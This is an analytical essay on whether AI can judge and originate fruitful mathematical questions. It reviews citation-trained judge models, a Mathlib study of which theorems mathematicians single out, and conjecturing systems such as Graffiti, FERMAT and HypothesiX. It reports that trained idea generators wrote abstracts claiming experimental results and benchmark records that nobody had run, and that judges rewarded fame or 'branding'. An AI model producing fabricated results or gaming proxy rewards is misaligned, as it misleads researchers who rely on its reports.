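Braverman uses gold to illustrate how people assign value. If someone discovered how to make gold cheaply, its price would collapse within hours, and nobody would accuse appraisers of unfairly changing their standards. Mathematicians can likewise value proofs less now that AI produces them easily. But a value that people assign can still be partly predictable, since anyone who heard about the gold discovery could guess that the price would fall. To the extent that mathematicians' preferences are regular, a model could learn to predict which questions they will want to pursue.

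Braverman answers that his point is "categorical," meaning that people are the reference point however good the machine becomes. A waiter who guesses every order correctly still hasn't decided what the customers want. This argument defends human authority, but it doesn't rule out AI becoming very good at proposing questions, which is what the extended reading requires.

Collas disputes the prediction itself. He argues that a model trained to rank definitions learns from an existing measure, whereas a good definition is one that people can later build on, which isn't yet known when the model ranks it. This is true, but Grothendieck didn't have that information in 1958 either. Collas needs a reason to think that people handle the missing information better than a model would.

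Collas argues that, in practice, investigating a question builds the understanding a mathematician needs to decide where to look next. He uses this against the fear that mathematicians will survive only as a "taste-labelling layer", paid to tell models what is interesting while the models make the discoveries. He argues that labelers cut off from discovery would lose the judgment that made their labels useful. Braverman similarly says that a community is a credible reference point only if plenty of its members do mathematics. These are good reasons to keep people involved in research, but they don't show that an AI system that also investigated its own questions would fail to develop judgment.

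### Who pays for the computing

Mathematicians may lack the power to set the direction of their field, even if they have the right to do so. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes the declaration's central complaint, that AI companies' push to solve problems "as a benchmark" harms mathematics and its community.

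A company can steer the field by picking problems that will show off its model. People already working on those problems may then give up, much as mathematicians left foliations when Thurston was proving theorems too quickly. The companies also tend to pick the same problems. Litt notes that after Claude found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an internal OpenAI model replicated it, and that Anthropic replicated many of OpenAI's results. Collas adds that mathematicians increasingly depend on tools they don't own. OpenAI has offered 100,000 scientists free access, which it could withdraw.

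In *Only Anatevka*, Ethan Sussman (2026), a postdoctoral researcher at Northwestern University, puts more of the responsibility on mathematicians. A petition had warned that people proving the same results as an AI system "may be forced to abruptly abort" their projects. Sussman asks, "Forced by whom?" He answers that the pressure comes largely from how mathematicians reward one another, which doesn't match the value they say they place on understanding. If he is right, mathematicians could change that pressure themselves. Etingof and Gerovitch, for example, propose hiring people on the basis of talks, discussion and collaborative work as well as papers.

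Changing what hiring committees reward would not give mathematicians control over funding. Etingof and Gerovitch acknowledge that the profession's future depends on how society values and funds it, and that mathematicians are unlikely to slow AI's development much. Understanding AI describes a White House report that argued for moving resources away from "legacy" research institutions and used AI in mathematics as a case study. If executives and officials made these choices, people would still decide which mathematics matters, but not the people Braverman has in mind. If an executive let a model draw up the list of problems to fund, AI would gain some authority without mathematicians agreeing to it.

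### Could any result count against the view?

In a 2014 book quoted by Understanding AI, the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg predicted that if machines took over much of what people call research, mathematicians would "reclassify that research as 'computation.'" Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026 and then joined OpenAI's safety team, is impatient with such shifts. In response to the suggestion that AI would not be good at building theories, he told Understanding AI that people had said AI could speak but would never do mathematics, and then that it could do contest problems but never research.

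Braverman replies that moving the goalposts is part of a mathematician's job. This is hard to fault as a statement about values, because no benchmark score can show that people ought to care about something. But since the view is compatible with every possible score, it can't help us predict the next one. Anyone who uses it to reassure students that AI will always need people to find good questions is making a forecast, and Tsimerman's complaint fully applies to that forecast.

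Collas has a related difficulty, because his claim that machines can't mass-produce understanding is partly true by definition. He stipulates that "understanding" means human understanding and sets aside whether machines could have their own. Whether AI explanations help more people understand more mathematics is still an open factual question, and he allows that they might. This difficulty affects Litt less, because he has already assumed that AI will be better than people at nearly everything.

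Evidence could refute one version of Braverman's view, that mathematicians do in fact set the direction of their field. This version would be false if research followed AI rankings where specialists, judging for themselves, preferred something else. That would be hard to detect if the specialists' preferences moved toward the rankings. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind points out that what counts as mathematical understanding has changed before, and he expects AI to change it again. Mathematicians whose taste had shifted in this way would sincerely endorse the new direction, so finding out whether AI had led them there would require a record of what they valued before they saw its rankings.

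## Can fruitful questions be recognized in advance?

The extended reading and the taste account differ on whether a model can soon learn to tell good questions from poor ones before anyone has worked on them. Researchers can test part of this question by asking a model to predict what became of a piece of research, with the outcome hidden. The tests use proxies for fruitfulness, such as citations or whether mathematicians gave a theorem a name. Models now predict several of these outcomes well. How much this implies about fruitfulness depends on which outcome is predicted and how much of the finished work the model sees.

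### Training a judge on citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, introduce *reinforcement learning from community feedback*, in which the training score comes from how researchers responded to one another's work, measured here by citations. From 2.1 million papers published through 2024, they paired papers from the same narrow category and about the same time, because older papers and papers in busy fields collect more citations regardless of quality. They kept a pair only if the more-cited paper led by at least eight citations and by at least 30% of its own total. This left 720,341 pairs, 32,182 in mathematics and 83% in physics.

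A language model reads the titles, abstracts and publication dates of two papers, reasons in writing, and predicts which has more citations. It does this eight times for each pair. Training then works much as it does with Lean proofs, except that answers score 1 or 0 according to the citation record.

Tong and colleagues tested the resulting judge on 1,000 pairs of papers it had not trained on, in which the two citation counts differed by at least 32 and by at least 50%. They showed it each pair in both orders and counted a success only if it was right both times, so random guessing would score 25%. They trained two sizes of the open language model Qwen3, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, and compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had no citation training. The table gives the percentage of mathematics pairs that each model got right.

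| Model | Papers through 2024 | Papers from 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 4B, before citation training | 71.1 | 69.2 |
| Qwen3 4B, after | 82.8 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3 30B, before citation training | 79.9 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3 30B, after | 89.7 | 86.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.8 | not reported |

The larger model scored 79.9% before citation training, which fits the premise that judgment can carry over from general training. Citation training added about ten points, which fits the premise that a model can also learn from what became of past questions. Some of the improvement doesn't require mathematical examples, since a copy trained only on computer science papers rose from 79.9% to 83.3% on mathematics.

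But the scores on older papers may partly reflect memory. The one detailed example from pure mathematics compares two papers from 2014, one on a version of a basic result called the Yoneda lemma and the other on results that bear on several areas of algebra. The smaller judge chose the Yoneda paper because the lemma is fundamental. The larger judge correctly chose the other paper, on the grounds that more people would use it. Mathematicians had been using both papers for more than ten years by the time these models existed, so their training text could contain traces of that use.

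The papers from 2025 are a better test of foresight. Only 104 of those 904 pairs are in mathematics, so the larger judge's 86.5% means 90 correct pairs, up from 81 before training. The smaller judge got three more pairs right than the larger one, a difference well within chance. Some of these papers appeared before the Qwen3 models did. But the models can't have seen the papers from September to December, and on those, citation training still raised the larger model's score across all fields from 69.6% to 81.4%.

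This test has a different weakness, which is its short follow-up period. Tong and colleagues took the citation counts from a database snapshot of 22 July 2026, when no paper had been out for much more than a year and a half. A paper can attract early attention in that time, but Weil's would have had little beyond that.

To the extent that citations track good judgment, these results weaken the argument that the written record leaves out what a model would need. The judge had only titles, abstracts and dates, with no seminar recordings or abandoned drafts, and no apprenticeship of the kind Polanyi describes.

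### A tournament of ideas

Tong and colleagues then used the smaller trained judge to train a second model that proposes ideas. The second model reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025 and writes eight follow-up ideas. The judge compares each idea with all the others, 28 comparisons in all, and an idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

rᵢ = (1/(G − 1)) Σ s(oᵢ, oⱼ), summed over all j ≠ i,

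where G is the number of ideas, oᵢ is the idea receiving the reward, and s(oᵢ, oⱼ) is 1 if oᵢ beats oⱼ and 0 if it loses. An idea that beats five of the other seven gets 5/7, or about 0.71.

This avoids the problem of a model learning nothing when it fails at all eight proofs. The 28 wins average 3.5 per idea, and each idea can only win a whole number of comparisons, so the eight rewards can never all be equal. But the tournament only ranks ideas against one another, so the best of eight worthless ideas can get the same reward as the best of eight brilliant ones.

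Tong and colleagues had their trained model and its untrained version each propose an idea for 200 papers. Three other language models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, then voted on which idea would be cited more if published. The larger trained model won 81.5% of the time. When Tong and colleagues repeated the training with a judge that had never seen the citation data, the trained model still won 73.0% of the time. So 23 of the 31.5 points above an even split didn't depend on citation training. Training a model against one language model judge seems to improve how three others rate its ideas, even when that judge hasn't learned from citations.

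Tong and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that nobody has pursued the proposed ideas. The format makes this worse, because the model writes each idea as the abstract of a finished paper, with made-up results. One abstract describes a way of training AI systems to explore unusual solutions and reports that it finds more correct answers without losing precision, although no such experiment took place. Gemini 3 Pro chose this idea over its rival partly because it was "better-branded".

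Tong and colleagues defend the panel by noting that it picks the more cited of two real papers 84.4% of the time. That accuracy may not carry over to ideas written by machines. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) reports that language models rating novelty become less accurate when other models wrote the less novel ideas, and that some then do worse than chance. In a blind study of 26 cases, *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) found that a model reading only the text often can't tell an idea that someone has carried out from an untested one. *HindSight* (2026) compared 200 generated ideas with later papers and found that the ideas a language model had rated as more novel were less likely to match any of them (a correlation of −0.29). Matching a later paper doesn't prove that an idea is good, but this test doesn't depend on how impressive an abstract sounds.

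Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, object that the pairs in Tong and colleagues' data have unrelated goals, so a judge can succeed by noticing which topic is popular or how an abstract words its results. They had a language model extract the goal and main idea, but not the results, from each of 100,000 computer science papers. They sorted the papers into five classes by citations per year, from fewer than a third of a citation to 40 or more, and trained a reward model to predict the class. It was right 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5 and about 20% for guessing.

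When this reward model trains an idea generator, it scores four ideas for the same goal, so a popular goal can't favor one idea over another. This is better than comparing unrelated papers. But each paper in the reward model's training data supplies only one goal and one idea, so the data has no examples of two ideas for the same goal with different citation outcomes. The model may therefore have learned more about which goals attract citations than about which ideas do.

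Kale and colleagues also used three language models to judge whether each generated idea was impactful compared with the idea in the real paper. By majority vote, the share judged impactful rose from 30.66% before training to 51.66% after. All three evaluators rated the trained model higher, but their standards differed greatly. For the same set of ideas, GPT-5.1 approved 19.9% and GPT-4.1 approved 81.8%. Training therefore led to ideas that language models rate more highly, but there is no basis for saying that half of them would matter to researchers. Here too, one idea from the trained model included a claim of record performance on two benchmarks that nobody had run.

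Models could learn to recognize fruitful questions by training on outcomes that don't depend on anyone's opinion. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes small models that learned to predict which of two ideas would perform better on a benchmark, before anyone ran the experiment. They did better than much larger general-purpose models. Pure mathematics has few such benchmarks. The nearest equivalent may be the number of open problems that a conjecture would settle.

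### What citations leave out

Citations measure attention, which can have little to do with a paper's quality. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) cites earlier research suggesting that citation counts reflect author visibility, journal prestige and network effects more than quality.

Tong and colleagues' judge learned to exploit this, as its written reasoning shows. It picked Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models over a paper about a little-known tool for extracting information from text, citing the Gemini report's "brand power". In another pair, it preferred a paper on training language models to one with computer-checked proofs about a system of logic, because the logic paper would interest fewer people. Both answers were correct. A model trained to satisfy this judge would be rewarded for proposing whatever is fashionable.

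Tong and colleagues tested whether author fame and topic popularity fully explain the judge's success. They built one set of pairs in which both papers are linked to the same computer scientist, and another in which both are on very similar topics. Citation training still improved the Qwen3 models by 8 to 12 percentage points on both sets. The judge also got better at predicting reviewers' scores for papers at a machine-learning conference, which it hadn't trained on. The larger model rose from 76.8% to 88.5% on this test, which is the best evidence that it learned something about quality. But it also improved from 78.1% to 86.3% at predicting Altmetric scores, which track mentions in news, social media and similar sources. The judge has probably learned about both quality and attention, and these tests don't separate the two for mathematics.

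Citations are also sparser in mathematics than in some other fields, and small citation counts depend heavily on luck. For the 2025 test, Tong and colleagues found 300 computer science pairs with a gap of at least 32 citations. In mathematics they had hoped for 200 pairs but found only 104, even after lowering the required gap to 12.

The most serious problem for research taste is how papers are selected for the data. The pairs leave out abandoned questions, as the historical record mostly does, so the judge was trained to rank only questions that somebody wrote up. The data also leave out pairs with similar citation counts, where judgment may matter most.

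### Which theorems mathematicians single out

Silvère Gangloff, who bet that current AI systems cannot propose new kinds of mathematical object, has also studied what mathematicians value. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) studies this through the choices mathematicians make while working. Most of the data come from Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, which has 237,115 theorems written by hand. Contributors single out some of these in three ways: they mark 3,205 as the main results of a file, link 414 from lists, including a well-known list of 100 famous theorems, and call 1,684 by a name in comments, such as "Fermat's little theorem". The three groups barely overlap.

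Gangloff tried to predict these choices from features that a computer can calculate as soon as somebody has proved a theorem. These features include the length of the statement, the number of hypotheses, the size of the proof, the longest chain of earlier results that the proof rests on, and how widely those results are spread across areas of mathematics. Each theorem's score is a weighted sum of the features. As a rival predictor, Gangloff used a language model with no special training, which rated each theorem's importance from 0 to 9 when given its statement but not its name.

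The measure of success is AUROC, the "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the probability that a theorem people singled out gets a higher score than one they did not. Suppose two singled-out theorems score 9 and 5, and three others score 7, 4 and 2. There are six ways to pair a singled-out theorem with one of the others, and the singled-out theorem scores higher in all but one (5 against 7). The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

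| Predictor | Main results of a file | Theorems on lists | Named theorems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length of proof divided by length of statement | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Later use in other proofs | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| Features of the statement alone | 0.674 | 0.800 | 0.793 |
| All features available once the theorem is proved | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Language-model judge, shown the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
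| Features and language-model judge together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

The features combined do better than any single one, and adding the language model helps further, so the two must capture partly different information. Given the proof as well, the language model ties with the features on main results and named theorems and does better on lists. Gangloff attributes this lead to the model having learned the canon, meaning the results that people teach and survey.

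The scores for features weaken Polanyi's argument, at least for theorems. A short formula can predict a good part of what looks like unstated taste. It gives higher scores to theorems that have long proofs relative to their statements and rest on deep chains of earlier results from several areas. Mathematicians may not consciously use any such rule, and the formula leaves plenty unexplained.

Gangloff also asked whether the three groups of choices follow the same standards. One way to find out is to fit a single set of weights to all three and see how much predictive power is lost compared with separate weights. For main results, the shared weights give an AUROC of 0.758 and the separate ones 0.783. Measured from the 0.5 of pure guessing, the shared weights keep

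(0.758 − 0.5) / (0.783 − 0.5) ≈ 91%

of the signal. For lists and named theorems they keep 99% and 98%. Giving algebra, probability and other subfields their own weights didn't improve the predictions. Individual authors do have stable preferences of their own, but these are small.

This bears on the apprenticeship argument, because a common formula should have done badly if each mathematical community passed on its own standards through personal contact. Gangloff warns that the mathematicians whose judgments produced the labels share a similar education and canon, so their agreement doesn't show that the standards are objective. But an AI-originated research program only needs these same mathematicians to take it up. If people assign importance, as Braverman argues, the shared weights suggest that they do so fairly consistently.

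An AUROC of 0.813 would make a weak filter for a system that tries thousands of questions. Suppose the scores of main results and of other theorems follow bell curves of equal width. A cutoff that keeps 90% of the main results then also keeps about half of the other theorems. Since main results are only 1.4% of all theorems, they would be little more than 2% of what passes. A much stricter cutoff, which lets through 1% of the other theorems, would raise that share to about one in six but discard 86% of the main results. That loss might be acceptable for a machine that can produce theorems in large numbers, though not for a person who has one good idea a year. Gangloff's results therefore give some support to the premise that mass production plus a filter could work.

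### From finished theorems to open questions

Many of Gangloff's features describe the proof, which someone deciding whether to work on a conjecture doesn't have. With the statement alone, the AUROC for main results falls from 0.783 to 0.674. Gangloff also tried to predict which results in 20,144 ordinary research papers the authors had chosen to state in the introduction. Features of the statement reached only 0.529, barely better than guessing, while the language model, which also saw only the statement, reached 0.669. It did slightly better still on papers posted after its release, so it wasn't relying on memory. Its rating is therefore the more relevant predictor for open questions. However, somebody had already proved every statement it rated, often after adjusting the statement until a proof worked.

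The theorems that people single out are also not necessarily the fruitful ones. Once the features were known, a theorem's later use in other proofs added no information about whether it had been singled out. Gangloff tested influence more directly by trying to predict which numbered results later papers would cite. The features and the language model together scored 0.601. The authors' own judgment, measured only by whether they had put a result in the introduction and whether they had called it a theorem or a lemma, predicted citations better, scoring 0.625. Adding the machine predictions improved that score slightly.

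Choosing a question also means choosing how to state it, and the features barely help with this. For 1,467 theorems that people had singled out, Gangloff had a language model write special cases, weaker versions, generalizations and trivial variants, and kept those that another model could prove. With the surrounding text included, the features often picked out the original theorem, but that text had been written to lead up to it. Without the text, they ranked the original first in 33% of groups, compared with 21% for guessing. When Gangloff fitted the weights without any special cases and removed features that revealed how a variant had been made, the features ranked a special case above the original theorem 84% of the time.

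Definitions are harder still. Contributors to Mathlib mark 2,735 of its 43,306 definitions as main ones. The features predict these with an AUROC of 0.609 and the language model with 0.549. Later use, which added nothing for theorems, does best at 0.677. But the form of a definition said almost nothing about how much people would go on to use it. Gangloff concludes that theorems are valued for what they contain and definitions for what they make possible. This supports Collas's argument that a good definition is one people can later build on, and it leaves the argument about new kinds of object untouched. Gangloff suggests that an exploring system could keep a new definition provisionally and judge it by what it lets the system prove. (Some systems already learn what is interesting from their own exploration, without reference to what people choose.)

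Two studies use questions instead of finished theorems. *A Matter of Interest* (2025) compares language models' ratings of mathematics problems with ratings by people who had studied mathematics at college and by International Mathematical Olympiad competitors. Many of the models broadly agreed with people about which problems were interesting, but they did not reproduce the spread of human opinion and agreed only weakly with people's reasons. A problem that competitors find interesting may not lead to further research.

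Trehan and Chopra's test is closer to a research decision, though it covers only machine learning. They gave eight models the goal and results of a recent paper and two possible next steps, one recommended by the paper's authors and one from a similar paper. The models saw each pair in both orders and, depending on the model, chose the authors' option both times for 45.0% to 67.5% of pairs, where guessing would give 25%. Ten people who tried some of the same questions also found them hard. They saw each pair in one order only and agreed with the authors in 61% of their answers, where guessing would give 50%. A rule that picked the option worded more like the paper would have matched the authors in 80% of pairs, so agreement with them is a poor measure of taste. No one yet knows whether the authors' suggestions were fruitful.

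All these tests supply the candidates, but *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models come up with their own. Six models searched the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of computing and wrote more than 90,000 research proposals. Zhong and colleagues compared these with the papers that researchers published in 2026. Because research is varied, they also measured how closely the 2026 papers match one another. On ideas, the proposals matched the papers only about 18% as closely as the papers matched one another. Generating up to 17 times as many proposals didn't come close to closing the gap.

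A proposal that matches no later paper could be an opportunity that everyone else missed. To check this, Zhong and colleagues had experts rate proposals and real papers without knowing which were which, and they rated the unmatched proposals lowest. This counts against the hope that models have good taste that people don't yet recognize, although most of the six models tested were their developers' lighter versions.

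The proposals matched human papers much more often on the problem and the reasons for studying it than on the concrete approach. This must be partly because a broad problem is easier to match than a detailed plan. But if the difference holds up in mathematics, the prospects for AI-originated research programs are better than you would expect from the 18% figure, because a program can start from a good question without a plan for answering it, as Weil's did.

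## What machines have produced when left to set their own questions

An AI-originated research program needs a question that the AI came up with itself. A model can tell which of two papers will attract more citations without having come up with one. This is the second point on which the extended reading and the taste account differ. The evidence on it comes from software that proposes mathematics, which programmers have been writing since the 1970s.

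A four-step scale helps compare what the systems achieved. The first step is a *variation on a known problem*, such as Aletheia's generalization of Erdős problem 1051. The second is a *new conjecture*, meaning a previously unpublished claim precise enough to be settled. The third is a *new definition*, and the fourth is a *program taken up by others*. Even a clever rediscovery of known mathematics earns no grade. The steps are uneven. A computer can produce definitions endlessly, so a new one means little until somebody uses it, and reaching the top step depends partly on whether mathematicians are interested.

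### Programs before language models

Douglas Lenat wrote a program called AM at Stanford in the mid-1970s. He gave it about a hundred concepts from set theory and a set of heuristics, or rules of thumb (243 of them, according to Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025, *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*). Some heuristics built new concepts, for example by looking at extreme cases of old ones. Others scored each possible task for interest, and AM always worked on the task with the highest score. It arrived at the counting numbers, multiplication, the primes and Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes. It also picked out the numbers that have more divisors than any smaller number. Lenat had not seen these before, but Srinivasa Ramanujan had written about them in 1915.

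Lenat's program AM looked for examples instead of proofs, and Lenat interpreted its output himself. Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued in 1984 that Lenat's published account did not match how the program worked. AM receives no grade here in any case, because its best finds were already known.

In the 1980s, Siemion Fajtlowicz of the University of Houston got further with a less ambitious program called Graffiti. He gave it a collection of graphs (networks of vertices joined by edges) and a list of invariants, which are numbers that a computer can calculate for any graph. Graffiti proposed inequalities between invariants and discarded any that failed for a stored graph. Later versions also required each inequality to give a sharper bound than all the earlier ones for at least one stored graph. Fajtlowicz circulated the remaining inequalities among mathematicians, who proved some and refuted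 others.

One of them concerns the *residue* of a graph. Write down how many neighbors each vertex has, delete the largest number d, subtract 1 from each of the next d largest, and repeat until only zeros remain. The residue is the number of zeros. For a ring of five vertices the list goes

2, 2, 2, 2, 2 → 2, 2, 1, 1 → 1, 1, 0 → 0, 0,

so the residue is 2. Graffiti conjectured that every graph contains at least that many vertices with no edges between them, and in the ring it is possible to choose exactly two. Odile Favaron, Maryvonne Mahéo and Jean-François Saclé published a proof in 1991, Jerrold Griggs and Daniel Kleitman published another in 1994, and others later extended the bound.

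Several people worked for years on a connected set of results that began with a question generated by a computer. This is fairly described as a new conjecture with some uptake. It could generously be called a small AI-originated research program, but people had supplied the invariants, and a few papers about one inequality are a much smaller body of work than étale cohomology.

The Ramanujan Machine, which a group at the Technion in Israel described in 2021, searches for formulas for constants such as π and e. The group chose the constants and the general shape of the formulas, mostly *continued fractions*, in which each denominator contains another fraction. The program calculates huge numbers of these to a few digits, looks for matches with the constant, and then recalculates the matches to many more digits to remove coincidences. One of its formulas is

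e = 3 − 1/(4 − 2/(5 − 3/(6 − 4/(7 − …)))).

Stopping at the 7 gives 2.71833, while the true value of e is 2.71828. The group published the formulas and invited proofs, and mathematicians supplied several. Group members later noticed that many of the formulas fit together, and they defined a new kind of object, the conservative matrix field, to explain why. Because people made that definition, the program's own contribution is graded as a new conjecture.

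Graffiti also has a successor, TxGraffiti. *In Reverie Together* (2025), an account of ten years of its use, calls human collaboration essential to the program's development. It also sketches how the process might run without people. One agent would make conjectures, another would try to prove them in Lean, and a "Pessimist" would look for counterexamples. This plan would test whether a conjecture is true but not whether it matters, and several recent systems have tried to add that second test.

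### Learning what is interesting from a textbook

AM's weakness was that Lenat had to write its criteria for what is interesting by hand. Tsoukalas and colleagues tried to have a computer learn such criteria. They built FERMAT, an environment in which a program develops a mathematical theory one step at a time. FERMAT has nine rules for making definitions and four for making conjectures, and it passes each conjecture in number theory to an automatic prover called Z3.

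A few of these simple rules are enough to define the primes. The "exists" rule turns the relation "y = x × z" into "there is some z for which y = x × z", which is the definition of "x divides y". The "size" rule then counts how many x divide y, and the numbers for which that count is 2 are the primes. Nearly every other sequence of rules produces a dull concept, so the program needs a way to decide which concepts to develop.

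That decision comes from an *interestingness measure*, a short Python program that scores a concept given the theory so far. The language model GPT-4o-mini writes the measures. Each one guides a series of 60-second explorations. An exploration earns a point whenever it produces an item on a fixed list, and the search returns the best measures to the model to revise. In the full version, called EvoAbstract, a language model also periodically picks out useful pieces of successful measures and stores them in a library for reuse. FunSearch is the same search without the library.

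The number theory list had 180 definitions, conjectures and theorems from an introductory textbook, ranging from trivial facts about equality to Goldbach's conjecture. A second list had 67 items about the finite field with 27 elements. The table shows the average number of items found per exploration.

| How the program chose | From zero and "add one" | From basic arithmetic | Finite field |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
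| At random | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Hand-written rule favoring concepts that take few steps to build | 8.2 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Measures GPT-4o wrote in one attempt, on average | 5.3 | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| Best measure from FunSearch | 10.2 | 22.4 | 11.3 |
| Best measure from EvoAbstract | 9.6 | 24.0 | 9.8 |

Starting from zero and the operation of adding one, the guided explorations reached addition, multiplication, divisibility and the function that counts divisors. Starting from arithmetic, they reached powers and primes. But they found few of the listed conjectures. In the finite field, for example, they defined the operation of adding an element to itself three times, but never conjectured that the result is always zero. The learned measures also rated equality far too highly, which filled the theories with empty statements. Once an exploration had found the primes, the theory was so large that useful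 steps involving them were hard to find among the alternatives.

When GPT-4o had only one attempt to write measures of how interesting a concept is, its measures did little better than chance. A smaller model that could see which measures worked got roughly three and a half to five times as far as those first attempts in two of the three settings. A lack of feedback therefore explains GPT-4o's failure better than an inability to put taste into words.

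But these measures, like the judges trained on citations, learned from choices mathematicians had already made, so a brilliant concept missing from the textbook would have received no credit. Tsoukalas and colleagues also developed separate measures for each starting point. A measure learned in number theory that led to good concepts in another subject would be better evidence of general taste. FERMAT gets no grade because it was looking for known mathematics, but it did reach known definitions that nobody had written into its rules.

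### A new function for twin primes

Das (2026), in *Mapping Mathematical Hardness*, makes a bolder claim for HypothesiX, a conjecturing agent that combines OpenAI's GPT-5 with a reasoning layer and 71 files from Lean's library. Das measures the agent against the *Birch test*, which the number theorist Bryan Birch proposed as a mathematical counterpart to the Turing test. To pass, an AI system must discover a concrete mathematical structure without human intervention, and the discovery must be important enough to start new research, a condition close to the top step of the scale.

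HypothesiX produced 78 conjectures about prime numbers. Das concentrates on its response to a request for an inequality, simple but not trivial, between the number of primes up to x and the number of twin primes up to x. (Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13.) The agent responded by defining a new function:

B_Q(x) = Σ min(π(x; Q, r), π(x; Q, r + 2)).

Here π(x; Q, r) is the number of primes up to x that leave remainder r on division by Q, and Q is a multiple of 6 with no repeated prime factor. The sum runs over the remainders r for which neither r nor r + 2 shares a factor with Q. If Q is 6, the only such r is 5, and r + 2 is 7, which leaves remainder 1 on division by 6. Up to 13, the primes with remainder 5 are 5 and 11, and those with remainder 1 are 7 and 13, so B₆(13) = 2.

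The agent first conjectured about this function that the number of twin prime pairs never exceeds B_Q(x) + 2, for every allowed Q and every x ≥ 7. The inequality holds for Q = 6 and x = 13, where there are three pairs (3 and 5, 5 and 7, 11 and 13) and the bound is 4. Das checked Q = 30 and Q = 210 up to a million, found no exceptions, and concluded that a full proof is beyond current methods.

The conjecture is false, as simple arithmetic shows. Let Q = 330, which is 2 × 3 × 5 × 11, and again let x = 13. The function excludes a twin pair if either member divides Q, which now excludes all three pairs. B₃₃₀(13) is therefore 0 and the bound is 2, but there are three pairs. With Q = 30 or Q = 210, only the pairs (3, 5) and (5, 7) are excluded, and the "+ 2" compensates for exactly those two. The tests happened to use values of Q for which the conjecture holds.

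Replacing the 2 with a constant that depends on Q repairs the statement, and Das proves a version of this. Das also proves some of the agent's simpler conjectures, such as that replacing Q with one of its multiples cannot increase B_Q(x). The repaired inequality is weak. As x grows, B₆(x) approaches half of all primes and B₂₁₀(x) approaches five-sixteenths of them, whereas Viggo Brun proved about a century ago that twin primes make up a vanishing share of the primes. Das argues that studying the function can lead to a new *sieve*, the standard type of method for counting primes. This is possible, since first versions of useful ideas are often weak, but the only evidence so far is one researcher's interest.

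HypothesiX therefore produced a new definition that nobody had asked for, but a person still chose the topic, the two quantities to compare and which response to study. The episode also shows why the third step of the scale needs care. The definition is new, but nobody has proved anything about it that improves on what was already known about twin primes.

Simple filters remove much of what language models propose. Das describes an experiment by Chuharski and colleagues, who had GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Gemini write conjectures about a class of groups and code to test each one. Of the 792 conjectures, about 420 were distinct, and 40 of those survived the search for counterexamples. A few of the generated conjectures were already in the literature. Onda and colleagues generated more than 12,000 candidate statements from 40 files of Lean's library, and about 3,700 were valid and resisted automatic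 proof. False or unimportant conjectures can survive such filters too, so survival isn't a sign of quality, as the function B_Q shows.

To rate the remaining conjectures, Das proposes measuring how far each one lies from a cluster of known conjectures. A program turns each statement into a list of numbers and calculates the *Mahalanobis distance*, which accounts for how widely the known conjectures are spread in each direction. This compares the statement's wording and content with those of established conjectures, without calculating any values of B₃₃₀.

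### Twenty candidates for the next Riemann hypothesis

Wong, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures*, looked for conjectures whose proofs could reorganize a field. They reasoned that great conjectures tend to come from areas that already have stable numerical patterns, weak versions of a result and known obstacles, so they prompted the model GPT Pro to search such areas and not to imitate famous conjectures. GPT Pro produced 20 candidates and, given a second prompt, scored each from 0 to 10 for how fundamental, novel and potentially significant it was. Each candidate was then written as a statement in Lean.

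All 20 candidates passed every Lean test. Lean accepted them as grammatical, a search of its library found no theorem that settled any of them, and an automatic proof tool couldn't prove them. Wong and colleagues take this as a sign that the candidates have real content.

The list of candidates suggests otherwise. One is titled "Multi Direction Candidate Screening Draft" and another "Three Direction Conjecture List", so they are apparently planning notes that ended up in the output. GPT Pro gave both 2 out of 10 on every criterion, but they passed the Lean tests just as easily as the best candidate.

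That best candidate concerns random puzzles made of many constraints, which become unsolvable as the number of constraints grows. According to the candidate, a single mathematical operator determines when this happens, when algorithms start to fail and when proofs of unsolvability become long. The Lean version defines none of these things. It states that if an object belongs to a class labeled "C013.object_class" and has several other labeled properties, then a relation labeled "C013.relation" holds. The automatic tool has no definitions to use in a proof, so its failure to find a proof is not evidence that the question is deep.

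A candidate like this isn't yet a posed problem, because nobody could say what would count as a proof or a disproof. It might still suggest a good question to a specialist. Weil also named a pattern before anyone could define the holes that would explain it, but he could calculate both sides of the pattern in examples. Wong and colleagues did not try to find out whether any candidate is true. On the evidence they give, the framework has not produced a new conjecture.

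### Agents that choose their own directions

The Station is a simulated research community in which AI agents from several companies work for hundreds of turns without a central coordinator. They run experiments, talk to one another, and publish papers in a shared internal library. In a study of mathematics, they also got periodic holidays from their work, during which they received random prompts meant to encourage open-ended thought.

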